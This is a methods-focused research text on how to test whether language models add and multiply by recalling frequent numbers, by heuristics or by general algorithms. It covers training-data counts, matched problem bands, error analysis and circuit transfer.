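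For single numbers, it is usually simpler to run a script over a random sample of the training text. Cacioli fitted a curve to 6 million numbers from 500,000 web documents, and on that curve even a number as rare as 937 would appear about 1,800 times. The sampling error on that count would be around 2 per cent, or somewhat more because mentions of a number cluster in the same documents. Kim and colleagues found that random samples of 8.5 billion tokens from the same collection matched the vocabulary of standard tests almost equally well.

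A sample of that size is far too small for counting pairs. Suppose each of Cacioli's 6 million numbers had exactly one other number nearby, making 3 million pairs. About half of the numbers have three digits, so roughly 750,000 of these pairs would consist of two three-digit numbers. But there are 405,450 different pairs of three-digit numbers, so each would appear fewer than twice on average. Counting pairs requires the full text or a very large part of it.

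Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, also offers OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match a model's output. Ai2 presents it as a way to see where a model may have learned a sequence of words. It could help check whether a particular answer appears in the training data, but it does not replace a systematic count.

### What to count

A researcher who suspects that a model represents rare numbers poorly should count how often each number appears, while one who suspects that the model recalls memorized sums should count whole sums. Counting pairs of numbers within a window is a compromise, because it captures sums written in many different forms but also many pairs that appear together for other reasons.

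| Count | What it wrongly includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | Dates, prices, page numbers, phone numbers and codes | Number words such as "twenty-four" |
| Pairs within a window | Page ranges, times, sports scores and lists | Sums whose parts are far apart, such as totals in a long table |
| Whole equations | Wrong sums and arbitrary examples in computer code | Other phrasings, word problems and tables without signs |

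*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the numbers in training text as mostly round numbers, common dates and small integers. Seeing "24 December" trains a model on the token 24 but hardly teaches it to add. A useful check is to read a hundred or so random matches for a few numbers and note how many involve quantities. If 24 is common mainly because of dates and hours, its count overstates how much a model has been trained to calculate with it.

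Small choices about how to split text into words also change the counts. Razeghi and colleagues split the text at spaces, which treats "24," and "$24" as different strings from "24" and keeps "24+18=42" as a single string. Stripping punctuation first, as Kim and colleagues did when counting words, solves part of the problem, but a script that removes every punctuation mark turns 1.5 into 15 and 24/7 into 247. For numbers, it is safer to write a rule stating which characters may appear next to the digits, and to publish it with the counts.

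Counting an equation in training text requires searching for a list of forms, such as "36+48=84", "36 + 48 = 84" and "36 plus 48 is 84", each with the operands in both orders. The related subtraction, 84 − 36 = 48, should have its own count, since a model might learn the sum from it. Even with a long list, a count of zero means only that the listed forms are missing.

Pair counts also need a correction, because two common numbers will often appear together by chance. A standard measure compares the share of windows containing both numbers with the share expected if the two were unrelated:

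$$\text{association}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If 24 appears in 1 per cent of windows and 60 in 0.5 per cent, they would appear together by chance in 0.005 per cent. If they actually appear together in 0.02 per cent, the pair is four times as common as expected. A test for lookup should compare pairs with high and low association.

### Bands that differ only in frequency

The next step is to sort problems into frequency bands, or groups with similar operand frequencies. Dividing the numbers only into common and rare would reintroduce differences in size, so the bands have to match on everything else that could make a sum easier. Razeghi and colleagues suggest leaving out terms that appear fewer than a minimum number of times, so that the rare band does not consist of numbers that hardly appeared in training.

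For addition, the properties to match are the size of the operands, the number of carries, the answer and the number of tokens. The number of carries is easy to calculate from digit sums. If *s*(*n*) is the sum of the digits of *n*, then

$$\text{carries}(a,b)=\frac{s(a)+s(b)-s(a+b)}{9}$$

The sum 147 + 255 = 402 has (12 + 12 − 6) / 9 = 2 carries, where 12, 12 and 6 are the digit sums of the three numbers. The problems being compared should also match in the position of their carries, because a carry from the tens changes the first digit of a three-digit answer.

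The frequency of the answer can affect accuracy independently of the operands. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the letters or words in lists of 1 to 100 items. Accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number more closely than its size. For GPT-4 counting letters, the rank correlations were 0.88 with frequency and 0.76 with size. Counting has no operands, so the effect must come from the frequency of the answer or of the listed items, and the researchers used common items.

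To separate frequency from size, they also compared neighbouring numbers. They picked numbers at least twice as common as those one or two places away, then tested each with 100 lists and each of its four neighbours with 25, so that the average size was the same for the common numbers and their neighbours. The models were much more accurate when the answer was the common number.

Copying this design for arithmetic takes some care. On Cacioli's curve, 23 should be only about 3 per cent more common than 24, so a number that is twice as common as its neighbours must have some special use. It is often a round number, which needs less carrying. When 23 and 24 are each added to another number, the carry from the units differs only if that number ends in 6, so leaving out those problems removes the difference. The two are harder to match for multiplication, where they differ in more ways.

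It is often better to compare numbers ten apart, which share a last digit. In Llama 3, a researcher could use these three problems:

| Problem | Answer | Carries | First operand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 + 236 | 748 | 0 | Probably common, because 512 is a standard size in computing |
| 502 + 246 | 748 | 0 | Probably less common |
| 522 + 226 | 748 | 0 | Probably less common |

All the numbers are single tokens, and all three problems have the same answer. The average of 502 and 522 is 512, and the average of 246 and 226 is 236, so the operands also match in average size. The researcher would have to check that the three second operands are about equally common, and then build many more such sets. With only ten sets, the model would have to do better on the problem with the common number in at least nine for the result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

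Researchers can match problems by computer when there are too many to pair by hand. Cacioli used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the smallest total difference, to match 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar probability. The same algorithm could pair common problems with rare ones of similar size, carries and answer. Researchers should drop pairs that are still too different, even though this leaves fewer problems.

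### Regression when matching leaves too few problems

A regression uses all the problems and estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. For addition, a suitable formula is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\left[\log f(a)+\log f(b)\right]+\beta_2\log f(a,b)+\beta_3\log f(a+b)+\beta_4\left[\log a+\log b\right]+\beta_5(a+b)+\beta_6K+\beta_7T$$

where *P* is the probability of a correct answer, *f* is the count of a number or pair, *K* is the number of carries and *T* is the number of tokens. Adding 1 to every count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If β₁ is 0.3, doubling the frequency of one operand multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2 to the power 0.3, or 1.23, and raises an accuracy of 80 per cent to 83 per cent. A positive β₁ suggests that the frequency of single numbers matters, and a positive β₂ that the pair matters as well.

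*Embers of Autoregression* used a simpler version for the counting task, with the size of the correct number, its frequency and how common the listed items were. The number's frequency had a clear effect in all four combinations of model and task. Its size had a clear effect for counting letters but not for counting words.

This works only if frequency and size are not too closely related. The usual check is the variance inflation factor,

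$$\text{VIF}=\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

where *R*² is the share of the variation in one property that the other properties in the regression can predict. *Embers of Autoregression* treats values above 5 as too high, which corresponds to an *R*² of 0.8. In the counting task, the values for frequency and size were below 2. In another task, which involved swapping words such as "the" with the word before them, the probabilities of the input and the output had values above 10. The researchers could not separate the two by regression, so they ran further versions of the task in which only one of them was high.

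The VIF for frequency may not be low for numbers from 1 to 100. If frequency followed Cacioli's curve exactly, its VIF would be about 5 in a regression that included plain size. It would be infinite in one that included the logarithm of size, because frequency would then be a linear function of that logarithm. A regression can separate the two only if some numbers depart from the curve, as 24 and 50 do with their high counts. The formula above includes both size and its logarithm because, with plain size alone, the regression could attribute to frequency an effect of size that levels off as numbers grow.

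If the VIF is too high, the remedy is to choose operands whose size and frequency are less correlated. Dropping size from the regression would also lower the VIF, but the frequency coefficient would then combine the effects of size and frequency.

### What one-token answers do to multiplication

Even a good sampling method can produce a lopsided set if a later rule removes some of the problems. Suppose a researcher wants products of no more than 1,000, roughly the limit for one token in Llama 3. Then 7,069 ordered pairs of positive integers qualify. If the first operand is 1, the second can be anything up to 1,000. If the first is 2, the second can go up to 500, and the limit falls to 111 when the first is 9. That makes 2,827 pairs with a single-digit first operand. We double this to include single-digit second operands and subtract the 81 pairs counted twice, which gives 5,573 pairs with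 at least one single-digit operand.

Among multiplication problems with answers up to 1,000, 79 per cent include a single-digit operand. Without the limit on the answer, the share would be 1.8 per cent for pairs of numbers from 1 to 1,000. The same limit has little effect on addition, where only 3.6 per cent of pairs with a sum of up to 1,000 include a single-digit operand.

A circuit found on a random sample of these multiplications would mostly reflect multiplication by single digits, which are the most common numbers. Excluding single digits leaves 1,496 problems, or 759 if order doesn't matter. That is enough for a study, but matching on size and last digit may leave too few problems for two frequency bands.

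### What keeping only correct answers does

Circuit studies commonly keep only the problems that a model solves, since it is hard to trace how a model reaches an answer it doesn't give. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of common problems and 20 per cent of rare ones. This 70-point gap is close to the one Razeghi and colleagues found for GPT-J's multiplication. A researcher who starts with 1,000 of each is left with 900 common problems and 200 rare ones, so common problems make up 82 per cent of the final set.

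The effect is much smaller when accuracy is high. Llama 3.1 8B solved 98 per cent of sums below 100. Even if all its errors were in the rarest tenth of those sums, that tenth would make up 8.2 per cent of the sums it solved.

Starting with 4.5 times as many rare problems would equalize the counts, but the rare problems that a model solves are likely to be easy ones with small operands or no carrying. The two bands may therefore no longer match after filtering, even if they matched before. A researcher should filter first and match afterwards, report how many problems each band lost, and keep the problems the model failed for separate analysis.

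### How many problems each band needs

Small samples can hide a real effect of frequency or suggest one that isn't there. With *n* problems in each band and an accuracy near *p*, chance alone will produce differences up to about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

in 95 per cent of comparisons. With 100 problems per band and 80 per cent accuracy, this comes to 11 percentage points, so any smaller difference could easily be noise. Nikankin and colleagues tested their circuits on 100 problems per operation, which would leave only 50 for each of two bands.

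A true difference of exactly 11 points would also go unnoticed about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 11 as above it. The last column of the table gives the difference that a study would detect four times out of five.

| Problems per band | Differences that could be noise (points) | Difference detected four times in five (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 15.8 |
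| 500 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

These figures assume that the problems are independent, which they are not if many share an operand. If a model represents 937 badly, all the sums that include 937 will suffer together. With *m* problems per operand and a correlation of ρ between their results, the margin grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten problems for each of ten operands and a correlation of 0.1, the margin of 11 points becomes 15, so it is better to use many operands with a few problems each. Matched problems can reduce the noise, because comparing within each set removes the differences in difficulty between sets.

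### When the training text is closed

For Llama, Qwen and most other popular models, a researcher has to count numbers in text other than the model's training data, which is common practice. Cacioli used OpenWebText for Llama and Mistral models, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* used Dolma for models with undisclosed data, and *Embers of Autoregression* used C4 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

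Substitutes are probably reliable for broad comparisons. In any large collection of ordinary text, 20 will be more common than 870. But Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the numbers up to 10,000 in four documented training collections and found that frequency falls with size more steeply in some than in others. On Cacioli's curve, 100 is about 5.5 times as common as 900, whereas it would be nine times as common if frequency were exactly inversely proportional to size. The order is the same either way, so broad frequency bands would stay the same, but estimates of how much accuracy rises with each doubling of frequency would change.

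Comparisons between neighbouring numbers are riskier because they depend on what the text is about. Computer code probably contains many more mentions of 255 and 512 than novels do. It is safer to count in several collections, including one with a lot of code and mathematics, and to use a pair only if the same number is at least twice as common as the other in every one. These counts still cannot show what the developer added during midtraining.

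Errors in the counts also tend to hide a frequency effect, and the problem is worse when frequency and size are closely related. Suppose the substitute counts capture a share λ of the variation in true frequency, with the rest being random error, and size predicts a share *R*² of the variation in those counts. In a linear regression with both, the estimated effect of frequency shrinks to this fraction of its true value:

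$$\frac{\lambda-R^2}{1-R^2}$$

If λ is 0.9 and *R*² is 0.8, the estimate is only half the true effect, even though the counts are 90 per cent accurate and the VIF is at the accepted limit of 5. Part of the frequency effect is attributed instead to size, which a researcher can measure perfectly. Finding no frequency effect with substitute counts is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Researchers can also infer frequency from the model itself, as Deng and colleagues did from the length of each number's embedding. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) predicts how often a term appeared in training from how well a simple linear formula approximates the model's handling of a relation, such as the one between John Lennon and The Beatles. The paper proposes this method for studying open-weight models whose training data isn't public, but its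 examples are names and facts, not numbers.

Both measures come from the model's own representations, which may affect accuracy directly. If a model makes more errors on numbers with unusual embeddings, the embeddings could be the cause, regardless of how often the numbers appeared in training. Before using either measure on Llama, a researcher could test it on OLMo 2 or Pythia, where training counts are available, to see whether it correctly ranks numbers of similar size by frequency.

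## Tests on the model's answers

Researchers can test how a model does arithmetic by comparing common numbers with rare ones, using longer numbers, swapping the operands, changing the notation or examining the wrong answers. These tests need only prompts and outputs, so they work even on models whose developers keep the parameters and training text private. The results should differ depending on whether the model uses lookup, heuristics or a general algorithm, but each change to a problem also alters something else that could affect the answer.

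### Larger numbers

Lookup and heuristics should fail sooner than a general algorithm as numbers get longer. But numbers too long for a single token are also rarer, so either their rarity or their split into several tokens could explain a failure.

Singh and Strouse separated the two in the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They asked it to add numbers of seven to nine digits, which its tokenizer splits into groups of three from the left. Writing the numbers with commas splits them from the right instead. The table shows this for one sum, with a bar between groups.

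| Format | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | 830 \| 208 \| 0 | 352 \| 945 \| 6 | 118 \| 315 \| 36 |
| With commas | 8 \| 302 \| 080 | 3 \| 529 \| 456 | 11 \| 831 \| 536 |

After eight worked examples, GPT-3.5 got 75.6 per cent of the sums right when the numbers were written without commas and 97.8 per cent when they were written with them. Unusual separators such as # worked about as well, so the familiarity of commas doesn't explain the improvement. When the answer was longer than both operands, as in the table, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25 per cent. In almost all of the errors on these sums, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The numbers are the same in both formats, so neither their size nor their frequency can explain the difference. A researcher who tested only the format without commas might have concluded that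 GPT-3.5 had no general method for long sums.

Tokenization still affects much newer models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5, which also groups digits in threes from the left, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Number frequency cannot explain this, because a random 30-digit number is no more common in training data than one with 29 or 31 digits.

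Accuracy that rises with length is weak evidence that a model uses heuristics. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* that a consistent algorithm should never be more accurate on longer numbers than on shorter ones. They found that many models' accuracy fell on numbers of four to six digits, then rose on those of eight to ten. In models that group digits, uneven groups could cause this pattern. The pattern is also hard to see in their detailed results for Qwen 2.5 7B, which processes each digit separately. Its accuracy fell from 99 per cent on three-digit numbers to 79 per cent on nine-digit ones, then stayed at 79 per cent up to 13 digits.

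Models with one token per digit don't split numbers into uneven groups of digits. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested one such model, Gemma 2 2B, on numbers of up to nine digits and reported that it does not use general rules. But longer numbers still take more tokens in this model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of their rarity.

Researchers can avoid the frequency confound by using more numbers in each sum instead of longer ones. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that Llama 3 8B is right about half the time when it adds seven two-digit numbers. The numbers are all common and take one token each, but there are about 10¹⁴ possible problems, far more than the training data could contain. Levy and Geva make this point in response to Razeghi and colleagues, whose frequency results came from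 an older model.

The figure of 10¹⁴ counts every order of the same seven numbers separately. Ignoring order leaves about 24 billion problems. At 15 tokens each, half of them would still take up more than 1 per cent of Llama 3's training text, so the model can't have stored them all. The result therefore rules out lookup of whole sums, but the model could have looked up the smaller sums at each step. Adding the numbers one at a time requires only a table of about 60,000 entries, pairing each running total up to 594 with each next number up to 99.

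### Swapped operands

Swapping the operands of a sum leaves the numbers, their tokenization and the answer unchanged. If a model stores each ordered pair separately, it may answer 36 + 48 correctly but not 48 + 36, depending on which appeared in its training data. An algorithm should do equally well on both, as should heuristics that treat the two operands alike.

Yan and colleagues tested models on 50,000 pairs of sums, A + B and B + A, with numbers of up to 20 digits. Qwen 2.5 7B got A + B right and B + A wrong for 7,442 pairs, or 15 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 27 per cent. The researchers take such results as evidence that the models haven't grasped addition.

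These percentages are close to what random errors would produce. Qwen's overall accuracy was 83 per cent, so if its errors on the two orders were independent, it would get the first right and the second wrong in 14 per cent of pairs (0.83 × 0.17). The same calculation gives 25 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy was 43 per cent. The swap therefore adds little to the accuracy figures.

In a stricter version of the test, the researchers sampled ten answers per problem with some randomness, and counted the pairs in which a model got one order right and the other wrong all ten times. There were 6 such pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, 151 for Qwen and 1,771 for Llama 3.3 70B. This version is more informative because chance errors would rarely be this consistent. To test for lookup, a researcher could check whether the order that the model gets right is also the more common one in training text. But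 the prompts asked for step-by-step solutions, so even these pairs are weak evidence about how a model adds in a single pass.

### Other number bases

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 35, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three units. We write 3 and carry 1, so the answer is 63, whereas in decimal it would be 62. Stored decimal sums and rules about decimal last digits give wrong answers here, but a general method of adding and carrying still works if it carries at nine instead of ten.

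Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four models on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. They also checked whether the models understood the notation by asking which number follows a given one. The table gives GPT-4's results in per cent.

| GPT-4's task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, direct answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
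| Addition, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, step by step with 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Naming the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, but when it answered sums without working through them, it got fewer than a quarter right. It did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to bases 8 and 16 appearing more often in text, because programmers use them. If they are right, the frequency of a notation affects accuracy, as the frequency of a number seems to.

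Unlike the test with larger numbers, the base-9 test uses operands that are as common as before, so rare operands cannot explain the failure. A base-9 number such as 27 looks the same as an ordinary number, and the tokenizer treats it in the same way. Researchers should leave out sums that need no carry in base 9, such as 23 + 41, because they have the same answer in both bases.

A model can fail in base 9 and still have a general method for adding decimal numbers. In base 9, 27 means twenty-five. If a model represents it internally as twenty-seven, even a perfect decimal algorithm will answer 27 + 35 with 62, when the correct base-9 answer is 63. To get 63, the model has the extra task of converting the numbers first or learning to carry at nine. The effect of worked examples supports this explanation. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. They contain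 at most 32 columns of digits to add, while base 9 has 81 possible pairs of digits, so GPT-4 must have worked out many of the column sums itself. Wu and colleagues point out that the improvement levelled off with a gap remaining, and they doubt that more examples would close it.

They also argue that GPT-4 relies on memorized decimal sums because its accuracy declines more slowly in base 10 as numbers grow. Between two-digit and four-digit sums, accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base 10 and from 38.6 to 14.6 per cent in base 9. A slower decline in base 10 doesn't require memorization. If GPT-4 makes errors at a fixed rate per digit, doubling the number of digits squares its accuracy. In base 9 that predicts 0.386², or 15 per cent, almost exactly the measured figure. In base 10 it predicts 96 per cent, so accuracy fell faster than a fixed error rate implies.

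### Unfamiliar symbols

Yan and colleagues kept base 10 but replaced the digits with letters. In the version they print, 0 to 9 become u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c. The prompt lists the sum of every pair of symbols, explains how to carry and gives two worked examples. These are some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81 | 7.51 |
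| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92 | 16.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.16 | 55.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.63 | 4.01 |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 74.19 | 27.19 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns and have no abstract rule for addition. Accuracy would collapse on new symbols if the models used lookup or heuristics that depend on the usual digits, but also if they used an algorithm that works only on those digits. The circuits that researchers have found do start from a model's representation of ordinary numbers. Failure with new symbols therefore doesn't rule out a general method for decimal numbers, though success would be good evidence of a general method.

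The letters also change the tokenization. Under this code, 5687 becomes "very", a common word that a tokenizer is likely to encode as a single token. The model then has to spell the word before it can add. Spaces between the letters would avoid this.

Including long numbers also makes the collapse look worse. Qwen 2.5 7B got only 0.58 per cent of all the symbolic sums right, but between 29 and 55 per cent of those with numbers of up to three digits, depending on the experiment. The shorter sums are more relevant to circuit studies of small numbers.

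One experiment used digits as the new symbols, so that 0 might stand for 1. Qwen's accuracy on numbers of up to three digits was 1.3 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for letters. The model has to ignore each digit's usual meaning, which may be harder than learning a new symbol. The splitting of letters into tokens cannot explain the low accuracy with digits.

To find out whether the notation or the arithmetic causes the failure, a researcher can test the steps separately. *Semantic Deception* (2025) uses the same five additions throughout and changes only the symbols, so differences between prompts cannot come from the arithmetic. The model first has to translate each sum into ordinary digits and then add. If it translates both numbers correctly in a share *t* of problems and adds ordinary numbers correctly in a share *s*, its accuracy should be about

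$$\text{accuracy}\approx t\times s$$

If *t* is 60 per cent and *s* is 99 per cent, the expected accuracy is 59 per cent. A result close to that would suggest that the arithmetic is intact. If the model also has to answer in symbols, translating the answer back into symbols adds a third factor.

### Errors in a single digit

Wrong answers can be more informative than an accuracy score. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with answers below 1,000, and found that most of its wrong answers differed from the correct one by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. For example, when asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831. GPT-4o made similar errors when adding 20 numbers.

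If wrong answers were random, few would be wrong in exactly one digit. Only 27 of the 999 other numbers below 1,000, or about 3 per cent, differ from 833 in this way. A model that estimated the total and was slightly off would also make many single-digit errors, such as 831, but it would seldom be off by a multiple of 10.

If the model looked up whole sums in a table and an entry were missing, we would have no reason to expect this pattern. We would expect it if the model used heuristics, or if it added column by column and sometimes made a mistake in one column. The size of the error can help distinguish these two explanations. A missed carry usually makes a digit too small by 1, as in 823, while 633 is off by 200, which suggests that the model misread a digit or misjudged the size.

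### Errors in carrying

Baeumel and colleagues propose that models look only one digit ahead for a carry. If this lookahead account is right, the first digit should be unreliable only when the tens digits add up to 9. They tested this on sets of 100 sums of three-digit numbers, and the table gives the percentage of first digits that were right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
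|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tens make 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77 | 94 | 100 |
| Tens make 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 80 | 100 |

Mistral and Gemma write answers one digit at a time and make errors where the account predicts. Llama 3 does not make these errors when the whole answer fits in one token. On six-digit numbers, which take two tokens, it often gets the last digit of the first token wrong when that digit depends on a carry that starts two places to its right. Testing Llama 3 for this error therefore requires numbers too long for one token.

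The account is too strict, though. A model with no information about the units could only guess whether to carry when the tens make 9. If it guessed "carry" 77 per cent of the time, it would get 77 per cent of the third type right but only 23 per cent of the fourth. Mistral got 77 per cent of the third type and 71 per cent of the fourth right, and Gemma got 94 and 80 per cent, so both must use some information about the units.

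Bie and colleagues found carrying errors in much stronger models. They looked for two kinds of mistake. In a close carry error, a model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, it adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The two kinds together account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while Gemini and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers.

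The close carry errors look largely random. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, its chance of getting a sum with *n* of them right is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A 75-digit sum typically has about 15 close carries. If *p* is 2 per cent, the model would get all of them right 74 per cent of the time. The position of the first error often fitted this formula well, although several models were more reliable near the end of the answer.

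Looking up whole sums cannot explain how these models add random numbers of this length, and their errors are ones that people make in column addition. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models use error-prone strategies and have no reliable method, but an algorithm with occasional slips would produce much the same results. Bie and colleagues did not test whether errors are more common with rare combinations of digits, as they would be if the models looked up parts of the sum. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer errors. Researchers need to switch off tools in these tests, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code.

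### Drift towards common digits

Training text can also influence which wrong answer a model gives. *Benford's Curse* tested six models on seven kinds of numerical problem, chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. Mistral 7B produced too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12 per cent of its output, compared with 10 per cent of the correct answers, and 8 and 9 were too rare. The bias was stronger in the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer, and these digits roughly followed Benford's law.

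This suggests that a model defaults to common digits when its confidence is low. It doesn't show how the model produces correct answers, so it is compatible with all three explanations. Some calculation errors also produce small digits. For example, a false carry that turns 998 into 1,098 changes the first digit from 9 to 1.

Comparing the frequency of whole answers can also mislead. If a model fails mostly on problems with rare answers, almost any wrong answer will be more common than the right one, even if the errors are random. It is safer to compare errors of the same size in opposite directions. When the right answer is 748, a researcher can count how often the model outputs 738 and how often 758, then check across many such problems whether it outputs the more common number more often.

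### Separating two explanations by their errors

If a model that writes one digit at a time gets some three-digit sums wrong, it might be looking only one digit ahead, or it might be biased towards small first digits. These four sums show where the two explanations differ.

| Sum | Sum of the tens digits | Wrong first digit under limited lookahead | Wrong first digit under drift |
|---|---|---|---|
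| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | None expected | 1 or 2 |
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 13 | None expected | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 4 | 1 or 2 |

An answer of 302 to the third sum fits both explanations. The fourth sum distinguishes them, because limited lookahead makes the first digit too large and drift makes it too small. If a model made 20 errors on sums of the fourth type and the first digit was one too high in 18 of them, drift towards small digits would be a very poor explanation. Even if errors in either direction were equally likely, 18 or more would be too high in only about one in 5,000 sets of 20 errors.

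Baeumel and colleagues describe models that answer 256 + 142 with 400 instead of 398. The first digit is too high, as limited lookahead predicts, but 400 is also a round number and probably more common than 398. The other typical error they describe is easier to interpret. For 246 + 155, models tend to write 391 instead of 401. Limited lookahead predicts that first digit, and 391 is not a round number.

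## Tests inside the model

A researcher who can read and change a model's activations or parameters can test directly whether it uses the same components to add rare numbers as common ones. Wrong answers can suggest how the model adds, but they cannot show whether the components are the same. The direct test still requires the problems with rare numbers to match those with common numbers in size, carries and token count.

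### Moving a circuit between frequency bands

The most direct test is whether a circuit found in one frequency band also works in another. The researcher finds a circuit on one sample of common problems, then measures its faithfulness on a second sample of common problems and on rare problems with numbers of the same size. The researcher then finds a circuit on rare problems and tests it on common ones. The two circuits should be equally large, because a bigger circuit usually preserves more of the model's performance. Everything outside the circuit should be replaced with average values from the band being tested, since averages from common problems might suit rare ones badly.

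Suppose the test gave these faithfulness scores, which are invented.

| | Tested on common problems | Tested on rare problems |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit from common problems | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Circuit from rare problems | 0.93 | 0.92 |

It is tempting to compare 0.78 with 0.95, but rare problems might be harder for any circuit to reproduce. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) instead compares a transferred circuit with the one found on the target problems themselves. If *F*ᵣ is faithfulness on rare problems, the shortfall is

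$$\text{shortfall}=F_r(c_{\text{rare}})-F_r(c_{\text{common}})=0.92-0.78=0.14$$

In the other direction, the shortfall is 0.95 − 0.93, or 0.02. The paper also estimates that two measurements of the same circuit differ by a median of 5.6 percentage points merely because the test problems differ. By that standard, a shortfall of 2 points is not meaningful, but one of 14 points suggests that the rare problems need something the common circuit lacks. If the rare circuit had scored only 0.80 on rare problems, the common circuit's shortfall on them would also have been 2 points, and the result would not suggest a separate mechanism.

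A shortfall of 14 points could mean that the model looks up common sums and calculates rare ones, or that it needs extra components to handle poorly represented numbers. Good transfer in both directions would show that the same components are enough for both bands, as one would expect from a general algorithm or a shared set of heuristics. It would not show that the model normally uses those components for common sums, because a model that has stored 25 + 50 may also be able to calculate it. A researcher can check this by switching off the components that appear only in the common circuit and seeing whether accuracy falls more on common problems than on rare ones.

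No published study appears to have run this test on arithmetic. The closest work is a study of words, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided Pythia's vocabulary into bands by frequency in the Pile, left out digits, and matched the words in four bands for length. They tested five models on a copying task in which each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten others and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. In each model, they found three circuits for each band and three for a mixture that follows natural word frequency, or 75 circuits across the five models. The table gives the accuracy of the transferred circuits in per cent.

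| Model | Circuit from rarer words, tested on commoner words | Circuit from commoner words, tested on rarer words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 43.1 | 29.3 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 91.8 | 86.1 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 96.5 | 91.7 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 92.5 | 83.4 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 92.1 | 71.7 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since the circuits from rare words were bigger in the four larger models. That explanation would weaken the apparent evidence, strongest in the largest model, that rare words need extra parts of the model. In a second task, on matching verbs to subjects, the circuits from rare words were not consistently bigger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

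The researchers then started from the connections that all the circuits shared and added those found in only one frequency band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (73.3 points) as on that one (75.6 points). Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that they have no reliable evidence that the models process common and rare words differently.

That conclusion may not carry over to arithmetic. The four larger models copied at least 92.9 per cent of words correctly in every band, so frequency had hardly any effect on their accuracy. Each MLP is also a single unit in these circuits. The late MLPs could contain both a table of common sums and heuristics for rare ones, and the circuit would then transfer perfectly between bands even though the two mechanisms differ.

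The method can detect lookup when lookup uses separate components. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and to recall a memorized pairing after another. In six of these models, switching off components had already shown that copying and recall relied on different groups of components. The circuit tests also found this difference.

How a researcher defines the circuit also affects the result. Keeping every output of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 points in the largest model. With a definition this broad, almost any circuit would seem to transfer.

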